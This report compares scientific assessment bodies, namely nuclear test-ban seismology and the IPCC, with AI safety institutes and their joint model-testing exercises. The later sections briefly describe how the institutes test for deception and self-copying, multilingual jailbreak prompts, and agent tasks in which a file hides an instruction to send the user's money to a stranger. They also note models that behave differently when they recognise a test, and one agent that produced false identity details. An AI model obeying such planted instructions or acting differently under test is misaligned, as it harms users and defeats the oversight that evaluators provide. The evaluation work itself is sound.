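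van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, found that the negotiations of 1982 to 1990 on how to verify this treaty and a related one changed attitudes about Soviet compliance and set useful precedents. They also describe people misusing technical arguments about verification for political ends. Both treaties entered into force in 1990. Better measurement removed one objection to them, at a time when Gorbachev and two American presidents wanted agreements anyway, so it is hard to say how much it achieved alone.

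### The test ban today

Good monitoring did not secure agreement on a complete ban either. The Conference on Disarmament could adopt a text only by consensus, and India blocked the treaty. According to IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026), the talks ended in August 1996 without unanimity. Supporters therefore took the treaty to the United Nations General Assembly, which adopted it by vote on 10 September.

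The monitoring system has since worked well. It recorded North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006, an explosion of under one kiloton, when the network was only partly built. But the treaty is still not in force, because all 44 states named in its text as having nuclear reactors must ratify it first. In July 2026, Tonga became the 179th state to ratify, according to the CTBTO's *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region* (2026). The United States and China have never ratified the treaty, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Russian officials blame Washington for the deadlock, and Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026) reports that even the voluntary pause in testing that the largest nuclear powers have kept since the 1990s is now in doubt. The monitoring system also has funding problems, according to The Brussels Times's *EU urges nuclear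 ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026).

Late in 2025 the United States and Russia both threatened to resume nuclear testing. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) reported that President Trump accused Russia and China of having tested already, which both deny. These charges have revived the old dispute about hidden explosions. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) described an American experiment with conventional explosives, meant to help detect the kind of muffled test that China is alleged to conduct. The seismologists narrowed the range of explosions that a state could hide, and governments now argue about the ones that could still go undetected.

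### What AI evaluators may lack

The five questions show why the seismologists did better after 1976 than in 1958 and 1959, though many of the same disputes faced them.

| Question | Missile defence, 1960–1972 | Test detection, 1958–1959 | Test detection, 1976–1996 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared causal beliefs? | Among the Americans; only partly across the two sides | On the physics, but not on small explosions | Largely |
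| A way to settle disputes? | None short of war | A joint report that each side read differently | Trials with shared recordings |
| Both rivals in the room? | Yes, unofficially at first | Yes | Yes |
| Access to those who decide? | Direct in Washington, indirect in Moscow | Close, with political instructions | Through the disarmament conference, slowly |
| Unwelcome findings published? | By Americans, rarely by Soviet scientists | Seldom | In reports that needed consensus |

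AI evaluators would face a disadvantage that these seismologists did not. Instruments in another country can record how much an explosion moves the ground, even if the state that set it off does not cooperate. Evaluators have no comparable physical measure of a model's danger and must rely on tests. A model's score depends on the questions, the tools it may use and how hard testers try to draw out its abilities, and the model may behave differently if it recognises the test. Engineers in a rival country also cannot observe a model while its developer keeps it private. A channel for reporting AI incidents, such as the one the American government announced with China in September 2026, depends on each side's willingness to report.

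AI data is also harder to share. A seismogram of an earthquake reveals few secrets, and scientists had exchanged seismograms long before nuclear weapons existed. The most important AI results may reveal how to build a weapon or break into a computer system, and companies own much of the rest. Evaluators also keep many test questions secret so that developers cannot train models on them. Joint tests of AI models can ease some of these problems, but mainly among governments that already trust one another.

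The seismologists also had a narrow question, which was whether someone had set off a nuclear explosion above a certain size. Asking whether an AI model is dangerous is closer to what the experts faced in 1959, when governments expected them to say whether a system was good enough. AI institutes could choose narrower questions, such as whether a model can complete a defined task in a computer attack without human help. Two countries could check each other's answers if both had access to the model. Their governments would still need to agree on which answers should count as a danger.

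## The climate panel and its government-approved summaries

Climate scientists have to answer a much broader question than the seismologists did: how people are changing the climate, what the effects will be, and how to limit the change. They answer it for governments through the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the United Nations Environment Programme founded in 1988. The panel has 195 member governments. Its volunteer authors assess published research instead of conducting new studies, and the governments then approve the summary of each report line by line.

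Before the IPCC existed, a handful of scientists began advising on greenhouse gases after a 1985 conference in Villach, Austria, and some of them called for new policies. The American government, whose own agencies disagreed about climate change, preferred a body in which governments held the seats. The IPCC took that form partly because officials did not want independent experts to speak for science on their own.

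### From outline to approved summary

Three working groups cover the physical science, the impacts of climate change, and ways to reduce emissions. Governments elect the scientists who lead each group, collectively called its bureau. Under the procedures that the IPCC (2013) last amended in Batumi, Georgia, a report goes through five steps:

1. Governments, observer organisations and the bureau nominate experts, who draft an outline. Member governments then agree on the scope, schedule and budget. Oil-producing countries have sometimes opposed terms such as "fossil fuel" at this stage.
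2. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors. The bureau makes the selection, may add people whom nobody nominated, and must aim for a range of scientific views and of regions.
3. The authors write a draft, mainly from peer-reviewed research. They must describe opposing views that have significant scientific support.
4. Outside experts comment on the first draft, and experts and governments on the second. Governments comment once more on the summary for policymakers. The IPCC later publishes the comments and the authors' replies.
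5. Delegates approve the summary line by line. They accept the full report as a whole, without negotiating its wording.

The authors attend the last step to make sure that any change is "consistent with the underlying report" (IPCC, 2024). A government can therefore get a true statement removed much more easily than a false one added.

Governments approve the summaries by consensus, so one determined government can hold up a sentence that all the others accept. The consensus rule affects even the minutes. In Bangkok in March 2026, Germany and France wanted the records of earlier sessions to show which country had said what. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *64th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-64)* (2026), Saudi Arabia opposed even counting the speakers on each side, and India said the numbers did not matter under consensus. The delegates put off the decision.

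### A common scale of confidence

Authors must say how sure they are of each main finding. In the fourth assessment (2007), they did this inconsistently. According to the IPCC's *Annex A* (2017), physical science authors mostly gave likelihoods, while impacts authors mixed likelihood with a separate measure of confidence. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) gave all three working groups the same two measures.

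Confidence runs in five steps from very low to very high. It depends on the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence, as SCNAT's *Consistent Treatment of Uncertainties in the IPCC* explains, and on how far experts agree. Likelihood is the probability of an outcome, and each term stands for a fixed range. GreenFacts, which publishes plain summaries of scientific reports, lists most of these ranges:

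| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not | above 50% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The two measures can differ. Anyone who tosses a fair coin can have very high confidence that heads is about as likely as not.

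A fixed scale is useful to delegates who distrust each other. Without one, a government could sign a sentence containing "likely" and later maintain that it had agreed only to slightly better than even odds. A request to change "very likely" to "likely" would also look like a point of style. Under the scale, it is a request to lower the minimum probability from 90 to 66 per cent, and the authors can ask what evidence supports the change. Outsiders can also follow how the science changes from one report to the next. In 2001 the authors thought it likely that greenhouse gases had caused most of the recent warming. They raised this to very likely in 2007, and in 2013 they called it extremely likely that human influence was the dominant cause. By 2021 they considered human influence on the warming unequivocal.

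But the scale has limits. Many of the probabilities rest on the authors' judgement, and psychologists have found that ordinary readers take "very likely" to mean well below 90 per cent. Future Earth's *Medium confusion* criticised the practice of grading evidence and agreement separately before combining them, because "medium" then appears on three different scales. Common terms would not have ended the seismologists' quarrel of 1959 either, because the two sides disagreed about the readings themselves. Such terms help most where experts already accept the same evidence. AI institutes do not yet have even common terms, so two of them could call a risk "moderate" and mean quite different things.

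### One adjective in 1995

Delegates had no such scale in November 1995, when they met in Madrid to approve the second assessment's summary of the physical science. The hardest chapter, led by Benjamin Santer of the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, dealt with whether anyone could yet detect a human effect on the climate.

Santer's team relied largely on patterns of temperature change, which climatologists call fingerprints. A brighter sun would warm the atmosphere at all heights. Greenhouse gases warm the lower atmosphere but cool the stratosphere, and sulphate particles from burning coal cool the areas near industrial regions most strongly. Measured temperatures increasingly matched the pattern that models predicted for gases and particles together, and natural variation was unlikely to have produced the match.

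Saudi Arabia and Kuwait, both oil exporters, objected to the team's conclusion. The chair of the meeting sent the authors and interested delegates off to work on the text. Stephen Schneider, an American climatologist, recalled that no Saudi delegate joined them. The argument eventually narrowed to one adjective in Santer's proposed wording, that the balance of evidence suggested an "appreciable" human influence on climate. The Saudi delegation rejected the word, and Bert Bolin, the Swedish meteorologist who chaired the IPCC, also thought it too strong. By one participant's count, delegates tried more than two dozen alternatives before Bolin proposed "discernible", which everyone accepted.

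It was a weaker word but probably a better one, since the team had good evidence that a human effect was detectable and much less evidence of its size. The claim kept its substance, and the team could defend it with data.

A second quarrel followed over Santer's revisions to the chapter. He had removed a closing section and some expressions of doubt while revising it to answer reviewers and match the approved summary. In June 1996 Frederick Seitz, a physicist and former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, alleged in the *Wall Street Journal* that the changes had corrupted peer review because they were made after governments had accepted the chapter. An industry lobby made the same charge. Santer and the IPCC's leaders answered that the rules had required the changes. Today's procedures let authors change an accepted chapter to match the summary, but they must list the changes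 in writing. The list protects them from charges of secret editing, but scientists' chapters can still be changed to fit a summary negotiated by diplomats.

### The figures deleted in 2014

In April 2014 delegates met in Berlin to approve a summary on reducing emissions. Figures in the draft sorted countries into the World Bank's four income groups and showed that upper-middle-income countries, including China, had produced most of the recent growth in emissions. Several developing countries objected. The 1992 climate convention had placed the main duty to cut emissions on a fixed list of industrialised countries. Grouping countries by income suggested a different list, and governments were about to negotiate what became the Paris Agreement.

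The delegates could not agree, so they removed the figures from the summary. The figures stayed in the full report, which governments do not edit line by line. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who had helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, complained that delegates had also cut about three-quarters of the summary's text on that subject. He saw a conflict of interest, because many delegates also represented their countries in the climate negotiations.

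Navroz Dubash and two others who helped write the report were more sympathetic to the governments. They argued in *Science* that no way of grouping countries is politically neutral. For example, two blocs might each emit 10 units a year, one with a billion people and the other with 2.5 billion. Accurate charts could give different impressions of these blocs. They look equally responsible in a chart of annual totals, but the smaller bloc looks 2.5 times worse in a chart of emissions per person, and the gap may change again if the chart covers everything since 1850.

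In Berlin nobody seriously disputed the emissions data, and more data could not have settled which chart the delegates should print. A safety ranking of American and Chinese AI models would raise the same problem, since someone would have to choose which tests to count.

### What approval gains and costs

A government cannot easily disown a text its own delegates approved. In October 2018 governments approved the summary of a special report on 1.5°C of warming. Two months later, at a climate conference in Katowice, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to "welcome" the report and would only "note" it. But none of the four offered a rival account of the science.

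Approval is part of why a full assessment takes five to seven years, and delegates can use it to cut content, as they did in Berlin. Many critics add that it makes the reports too cautious. That is harder to establish, because scientists are often cautious on their own. In 2007, for example, the panel's scientists projected a sea-level rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century, but left out the possibility that ice would flow into the sea increasingly fast, because they had no agreed way to estimate it. Many readers mistook 59 centimetres for the worst case.

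### Is the panel an epistemic community?

In the 1990s, some scholars applying Haas's theory described the scientists around the IPCC as an epistemic community and credited them with putting climate change on the political agenda. IPCC authors do agree on what causes climate change and how to judge evidence, and many privately want emissions to fall. Sonja Boehmer-Christiansen, a political scientist, replied that the scientists were united mainly by an interest in research funding.

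The panel fits Haas's definition of an epistemic community badly. Its procedures require summaries to be "policy-relevant but policy-neutral", which rules out the common policy aim that Haas thought essential. Its authors also range from ice physicists to economists, who often disagree about remedies. The panel is better described as drawing on members of an epistemic community, under rules that governments wrote.

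Haas had doubts about those rules. In his 2004 article *When does power listen to truth?*, he argued that scientific advice persuades governments best when experts develop it at a distance from politics and choose their colleagues on merit. Governments had kept tight control of the climate panel, so he expected them to learn less from it than from more independent groups, such as those that had studied ozone and acid rain.

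The comparison is suggestive, but it cannot isolate the effect of independence. Few companies made the chemicals that destroy ozone, and they soon had substitutes to sell, whereas almost every economy runs on fossil fuels. A government with few climate scientists of its own might also have dismissed a report by a self-selected group of Western experts. Haas's argument is more convincing for the summaries than for the chapters, where authors can publish findings that a government dislikes. The panel does well on three of this report's other questions about each case, because its experts agree on causes, have rules for handling disputes, and present their work directly to governments.

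### Shared causes, rising emissions

Governments signed the climate convention two years after the first assessment, the Kyoto Protocol two years after the second, and the Paris Agreement a year after the fifth. Even so, annual global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are more than 60 per cent higher than in 1990. Most countries submitted their latest national climate plans late, and together the plans fell short of the Paris goals, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *UN Climate Change Conference* (2025). The year 2024 was the warmest on record, at about 1.55°C above pre-industrial levels.

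Emissions might have risen further without the reports, and Britain and much of the European Union have cut theirs substantially. But the record supports Sebenius's view that countries with shared knowledge still have to bargain. A country that spends 10 units on cutting emissions may prevent 50 units of damage worldwide but only 2 at home, so its government can fully accept the science and still want other countries to pay. AI might be easier in this respect if a country that lost control of its own model would suffer early and heavily.

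### An absent superpower and a missing timetable

The American and Chinese governments both took part in the panel until 2025. That February the Trump administration kept an American delegation from attending a session in China. It also stopped nominating authors and contributing to the panel's budget, according to E&E News' *The IPCC said humans cause climate change*. The United States missed both of that year's sessions, its first absences since 1988, according to the American Geophysical Union's *USAA-IPCC Calls for Experts*. On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered a formal withdrawal from the panel and 65 other organisations and agreements, in a memorandum published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026).

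The IPCC replied that participation is voluntary and open to every member of the United Nations or the WMO, "with or without a formal announcement". The United States therefore remains entitled to participate, although it does not do so now, and a later president could send a delegation without a new treaty.

American scientists have stayed involved, with a group of universities now nominating authors in the government's place. By AGU's count, more than 70 experts who are American or work in the United States hold posts in the current cycle, including the former NASA chief scientist Katherine Calvin, who still co-chairs a working group. But Inside Climate News' *Despite Lack of Federal Support, US Scientists Continue Work* counted only 46 Americans among the authors of the three main reports, down from 210 in the fifth cycle. These scientists can still shape the chapters, but if the government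 stays away, no American official will have approved the summaries, and Washington will find them easier to disown. The government's absence has also left a budget shortfall and given European countries and China room for a larger role, according to Bloomberg Government's *Major United Nations Report Faces Budget Woes Amid US Pull Back* (2026).

The remaining governments disagree among themselves about when the seventh assessment's three main reports should appear. The assessment began in July 2023, and its authors are already drafting. Many developed countries, small island states and the poorest countries want all three reports in 2028, in time for the United Nations' second "global stocktake" of progress under the Paris Agreement. Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya have resisted. *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (Basu, 2026) reports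 that they say scientific rigour, proper review and wider participation need more time.

In October 2026 delegates in Addis Ababa failed for the sixth session running to agree on a timetable for the panel's reports, and the chair, Jim Skea, called the meeting a "profound disappointment", according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). They had narrowed the choice to four timetables (Bomzan, 2026, *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*). The last report would appear in September 2028 under the fastest and ten months later, in July 2029, under the slowest.

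Governments met again online and agreed on a 2027 budget early on 4 December 2026, which kept the panel from running out of authorised funds at the end of the month. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that they put off talks on the timetable until a session in Singapore in March. Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the working group on physical science, said the work could continue only "under very difficult conditions".

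### Lessons for an assessment of AI

In July 2024 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American research institute, and an AI governance centre at Oxford University brought experts together to discuss how scientists should assess AI risks for the world. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) drew on that meeting and took the climate panel as its main precedent.

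Pouget and colleagues wanted to copy the way the climate panel involves governments. Officials who help write an assessment are more likely to accept it, and they use what they learn in other negotiations and in domestic policy. Pouget and colleagues also wanted assessors to inform policy without prescribing it.

The study argued against adopting the climate panel's pace and its dependence on peer-reviewed research. AI companies release several generations of models in the five to seven years the panel takes to complete an assessment. Much of the best research on these models appears outside journals, and the companies keep the newest data to themselves. The study also warned that governments can dilute findings, especially when authors must estimate how likely a future scenario is.

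Two other bodies offered partial alternatives. Governments approve the summaries of IPBES, the United Nations-backed biodiversity platform, in less detail than those of the climate panel, and IPBES authors can use government reports and indigenous knowledge. The UN committee on atomic radiation, UNSCEAR, lets governments review drafts but not approve them. Pouget and colleagues doubted that such a light role for governments would suit AI, because radiation science is fairly stable and the committee avoids economic benefits and safety standards.

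The study concluded that no single process could be fast, independent and politically accepted, and proposed two. The United Nations would run a broad assessment over several years, with governments closely involved, while independent scientists would report at least once a year on the risks of the most advanced AI. The study named the AI safety institutes as a possible host for the scientists' report, but rated their network weak on inclusion because it had few members, mostly rich countries friendly with one another. It also suggested that institutes could collect confidential data from companies and share it in a form that protected trade secrets.

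Separating the reports would keep governments from slowing the scientists down. But governments could more easily ignore the annual report, which they would not have approved, and the report they did approve might describe models no longer in use. The deadlock over the seventh climate assessment shows that governments can also delay an assessment for years without disputing its findings, a danger the study mentioned only in general terms. Since 2024 the independent scientists' report has continued as the International AI Safety Report, and the United Nations has created its own scientific panel.

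## The UK institute and the network of ten members

The AI safety institutes that Pouget and colleagues considered as hosts for a yearly scientific report began with a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where Britain hosted 27 other countries and the European Union. Britain invited China despite fierce opposition, and China sent a group of academics led by a vice-minister of science and technology. China and the United States both signed the Bletchley Declaration, according to *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), from Stanford University's DigiChina project. The signatories agreed that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic harm through misuse or loss of control. They also resolved to support an "internationally inclusive" network of research on frontier AI safety, but did not settle who would belong to it or how its members would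 measure the dangers.

### A testing body close to the prime minister

The British and American governments each launched an institute at the summit. UK AISI took over from a taskforce on frontier AI. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave it the mission of minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances in AI". It would test advanced models, conduct safety research, and pass information between companies, governments and researchers. Ministers ruled out making it a regulator, and it would not certify any system as safe or take responsibility for a company's decision to release one.

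The government gave two reasons for running tests itself. Companies carried out most evaluations internally, so nobody else could verify the results. Tests that bear on national security, such as whether a model could help someone make a chemical weapon, also require secret knowledge that only a state has. The institute's first tests were to cover four areas:

- help that a model could give to criminals, hackers and weapon makers
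- harm to society, including bias, manipulation and damage to democracy
- weaknesses in the safeguards that companies put on their models
- abilities that might lead to loss of control, such as deceiving human operators or copying itself

The AI Security Institute, as it is now called, has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority use of the government's most powerful computers. Leading companies have agreed to let it test their models before release, though no law requires them to. The institute says that Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere have signed memoranda with the British government that include commitments to work with the institute, and that Google DeepMind shares data with it under a research partnership. A company that disliked a published finding could make the next test harder to arrange, which gives the institute a reason to be tactful.

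Few testing bodies have better access to government decision-makers. Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, also advised the prime minister on AI. In September 2026 the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that appointment and named Leung as security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce. Two months later the institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, published their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). But Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, described the institute as treading "a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow louder, since it advises a government that has not decided how far to regulate the companies whose cooperation the institute needs.

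In February 2025, the UK's AI Safety Institute was renamed the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the change at the Munich Security Conference, days after an AI summit in Paris. According to *UK AI Security Institute established*, published by the defence trade association ADS, the new name was meant to reflect a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and, according to the technology news site DIGIT, set up a team with the Home Office to study criminal misuse.

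The institute's work narrowed less than its new name suggests. Its website no longer lists bias and discrimination among its example research areas, but it does list loss of control, under the headings of alignment, control and autonomy. The closer tie to the defence ministry may matter more abroad than the new name, because it gives a Chinese engineer less reason to regard the institute as neutral. The change from "safety" to "security" is hard to express in Chinese, which uses *anquan* for both.

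### Joint tests that were mostly separate

In November 2024 the British and American institutes published their first joint results on a commercial model, an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They had tested it before its October release, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. The regulatory news service MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024) called the tests parallel, because each institute had run its own and then shared the results.

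The two institutes worked the same way on OpenAI's o1 a month later, and their hacking tests gave conflicting results. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* reports both sets. The Americans used 40 public challenges, of which o1 solved 45 per cent and the best older model 35 per cent, a difference of four challenges. The British used 47 challenges, 32 of them private. On those at the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", o1 solved 36 per cent and the best older model 46 per cent. Officials who read only the American figures would have reached the opposite conclusion about which model was the better hacker from those who read only the British ones.

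Both results can be right. Three of the additional American challenges that o1 solved concerned cryptography, where it was unusually strong, and the British set may have contained fewer cryptography challenges. The gap may also be due to chance, since the institutes warned that differences of a few tasks could fall within the margin of error. They also warned that o1 had trouble using the testers' software, so a version without these faults might have scored higher. Outsiders cannot find out which explanation is correct, because most of the British challenges are secret. In biology, outsiders cannot compare the institutes' findings, because the British published no biology results. The Americans reported that o1 performed about as well as the best older models on multiple-choice research questions.

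In July 2026 the two institutes issued joint findings on Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it performed well below the best American models. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The testers called these results preliminary and ran only a few tests because of how Kimi K3 was hosted.

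Moonshot was about to publish Kimi K3's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which would let anyone download and run the model. Foreign testers can examine such open-weight models without the developer's help. The Chinese government has no similar way to examine the most capable American models, whose developers keep the weights private.

### Ten members and three exercises

At a second AI summit, in Seoul in May 2024, governments committed to building a network of institutes. The US Commerce Department hosted the network's first meeting in San Francisco that November. The ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. They signed a mission statement, and more than $11 million went to research on AI-generated content, according to *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to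 Discuss AI Safety* (Jackson, 2024).

The Network has published three joint testing exercises:

| Exercise | Leaders | Models tested | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, November 2024 | United States, Britain, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | School mathematics, reading comprehension, knowledge questions in 14 languages |
| Paris, February 2025 | Singapore and Japan; Britain for hacking | Mistral Large and Gemma 2; Mistral Large for hacking | Safeguards in ten languages; hacking |
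| Vancouver, July 2025 | Singapore; Britain for hacking | Four unnamed models, two in each part | Fraud and data leaks by AI agents in nine languages; hacking |

The members mainly wanted to learn how to test together, so in San Francisco they knowingly used two tests that were too easy to reveal much about a modern model.

### Why three laboratories scored one model differently

One of the easy tests, GSM8K, is a set of school mathematics problems, each with a single number as its answer. The American, British and Singaporean institutes each gave it to the model Llama 3.1 405B. All three showed the model eight solved problems before each new one and had it write out its reasoning. A program then looked for the final number in the model's text and compared it with the correct answer.

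International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives the scores:

| Institute | First result | Final result |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9% | 96.2% |
| Britain | 94.8% | 94.8% |
| United States | 96.4% | 96.4% |

The institutes' first results differed by more than six percentage points. To find out why, they exchanged their code and logs of the model's full output, and read through them together. They traced the gap to two settings, the limit on how much the model could write and the way the program picked out the answer.

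Suppose the right answer to a problem is 72. If the limit cuts the model off halfway through its reasoning, it gets no credit, although it was on the way to 72. If the model writes "72 clips, or 6 boxes of 12" and the program takes the last number as the answer, it records 12. Both faults make a model look worse at mathematics than it is. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so Singapore's correction was equivalent to about 83 more right answers from a model that had not changed.

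The American and British scores still differed by 1.6 points, somewhat more than chance would usually produce. The British had not used the eight solved problems that the Americans and Singaporeans both used, which may explain the remaining difference.

The institutes also got different scores on SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes questions the given text cannot answer, to see whether a model will invent something. The American institute had the model reason step by step, spent time improving its instructions, and got 82.7. Singapore's gave basic instructions and four examples and got 77.5. The British institute gave basic instructions and no examples and got 73.3. There was no mistake to correct. The American score was closer to the best the model could do, while the other two were closer to what an ordinary user would get. The institutes kept all three scores and discussed the merits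 of each method.

Two rival governments would find this second kind of disagreement much harder. An institute could try harder to bring out the most dangerous abilities of a foreign model than those of a domestic one, then publish two accurate scores that made the foreign model look worse. The other side could see the difference in effort if the institute shared its logs. But the three institutes could share everything because they had chosen a public test and a model that anyone could download, and they did not share this way when they tested o1.

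### Judging harm in ten languages

In the second exercise the institutes had to decide what counts as harm, which is harder than checking arithmetic. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how Singapore's institute gave two open-weight models up to 699 prompts in each of ten languages, including English, French, Telugu and Kiswahili. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and "jailbreaking", which means trying to trick a model into ignoring its rules. A third model judged whether each answer was acceptable. Speakers of each language then judged the same answers, and their judgement was used when it differed from the model's.

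On average, 85.1 per cent of one model's answers and 73.7 per cent of the other's were acceptable. Safeguards were generally a little weaker in other languages than in English, and weakest against jailbreaking. English did worse than several other languages on privacy, which surprised the testers.

The human and automated judges disagreed on 18.9 per cent of the Japanese answers, 15 per cent of the Telugu and 10.6 per cent of the Mandarin. Most often, they disagreed about answers in which a model gave a warning and then helped anyway. In one case, a user had a lock of a named man's hair and asked whether it would work for a DNA test. The model explained what kind of hair a test needs and suggested consulting a professional. The automated judge accepted the answer because it was factual and contained a warning, but the human judge rejected it because the detail encouraged the user to go ahead.

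People also disagreed with one another, sometimes for reasons unrelated to language. Canada's team translated prompts into Hong Kong Cantonese but judged the answers by the law that applies to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt tested whether a model would help infringe the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The poem is under copyright in Britain until the end of 2035, but its Canadian copyright had expired in 2016, so there was nothing to infringe in Canada. The Network's members could treat this difference as minor. They had also left out political speech. Chinese rules differ most from theirs on that subject, and no translator could have settled what was harmful.

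*Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025) describes a separate set of hacking tests that Britain led. The members agreed beforehand on their instructions to the model, and all used Inspect, UK AISI's free testing software. This spared them much of the investigation that the first exercise had required.

### Testing agents

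The third exercise covered AI agents, which carry out tasks by using software tools. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) reports on both parts. In the part led by Singapore, two agents received 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly criminal, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless but contained a trap, such as a file with a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. Kenya's institute wrote ten of the tasks on fraud, including phishing and impersonation.

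The larger agent passed about 46 per cent of the tasks on average and the smaller one about 23 per cent. The pass rate measures competence as well as safety, because an agent failed if it behaved dangerously, refused a harmless task or could not work the tools. In English, about 30 per cent of the harmless tasks broke down during execution. As agents get better at using tools, they will complete more of the harmless tasks and possibly more of the criminal ones.

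Automated judges did worse here than with ordinary conversation. One disagreed with people on 15 to 36 per cent of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23 to 41 per cent. When an agent began a criminal task and then paused to ask a question, people marked this as a failure, but some automated judges passed the agent because the crime was incomplete. A few agents recognised that they were in a simulation. One produced false identity details while advising the user to treat "such simulations responsibly".

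In the hacking part, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open-weight models on 119 challenges, ten times each, and changed one setting at a time. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) lists the Office as one of three members that ran these tests. Most settings made little difference to the scores, but the choice of challenges mattered far more. The better model solved about two-thirds of one set of challenges and a tenth of the other, so a government could make the same model look capable or harmless by choosing one set or the other.

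Faults in the test environment also affected the results. In one challenge, four of ten attempts failed because the instructions called a file "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py". A keyword search found signs of faulty software or missing files in 40 per cent of one model's failures and 13 per cent of the other's. The scores probably understate what the two models could do, although more capable models might have worked around many of these faults. The testers found the problem by reading transcripts, and a rival who saw only the final scores could not have found it.

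### Who runs the tests

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) records what each member did in the three exercises. The lead institutes ran the models and built the analysis tools in all three. Australia also ran tests in the second and third, and France, South Korea and the EU did so in the third. Kenya and Canada translated prompts, judged answers and wrote analyses, but Adan and colleagues found no record that either had run a model. Automated scoring was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, whose speakers had the least control over the scoring tools.

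The records do not show whether Canada and Kenya wanted a larger role. A government that only translates and judges must trust another country to run the test properly. Kenya may trust Singapore to do so, but China would be unlikely to trust Britain or the United States.

The United States took no part in the third exercise, and by then its centre no longer had "Safety" in its name. The British team still used an American version of one of the hacking tests. Adan and colleagues found no joint exercise published after July 2025.

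### The network drops "Safety"

In December 2025 the members met in San Diego, alongside a large AI research conference, and renamed their group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* explained the new name as a renewed focus on the science of measurement and said that public trust was vital to the adoption of AI. The trade publication MLex reported the removal of "safety" from the name in *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025).

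Two months later, the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* listed what the members agreed on. Testers should decide what an evaluation is for before they design it. They should publish enough about their methods for others to repeat the work, read transcripts to catch faults, and state how uncertain their results are. They should also say whether they measured a model's best or ordinary performance, and test it in more than one language. Most of these rules address problems that arose in the joint exercises, and the first exercise alone showed the need for several of them.

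The open questions were more revealing:

- Should an evaluation start from a "risk model", a theory of how the thing it measures could lead to real harm?
- What should testers put first when they lack time and money?
- Which results and methods should they keep secret?
- How flexible should a standard report form be?
- How should they test a whole AI system, with its tools and safeguards, and not just the model inside it?

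The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the Network met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed its first guidance on good practice. The guidance covers how independent testers should choose a test, bring out a model's abilities, keep logs and make scores comparable. It builds on NIST's guidance, so the American centre influences the Network's methods even though it missed the last exercise. Individual members also published answers to some of the open questions, though none answered the one about risk models. Canada's institute argued for as much openness as possible, but would withhold test material on CBRN weapons and hacking.

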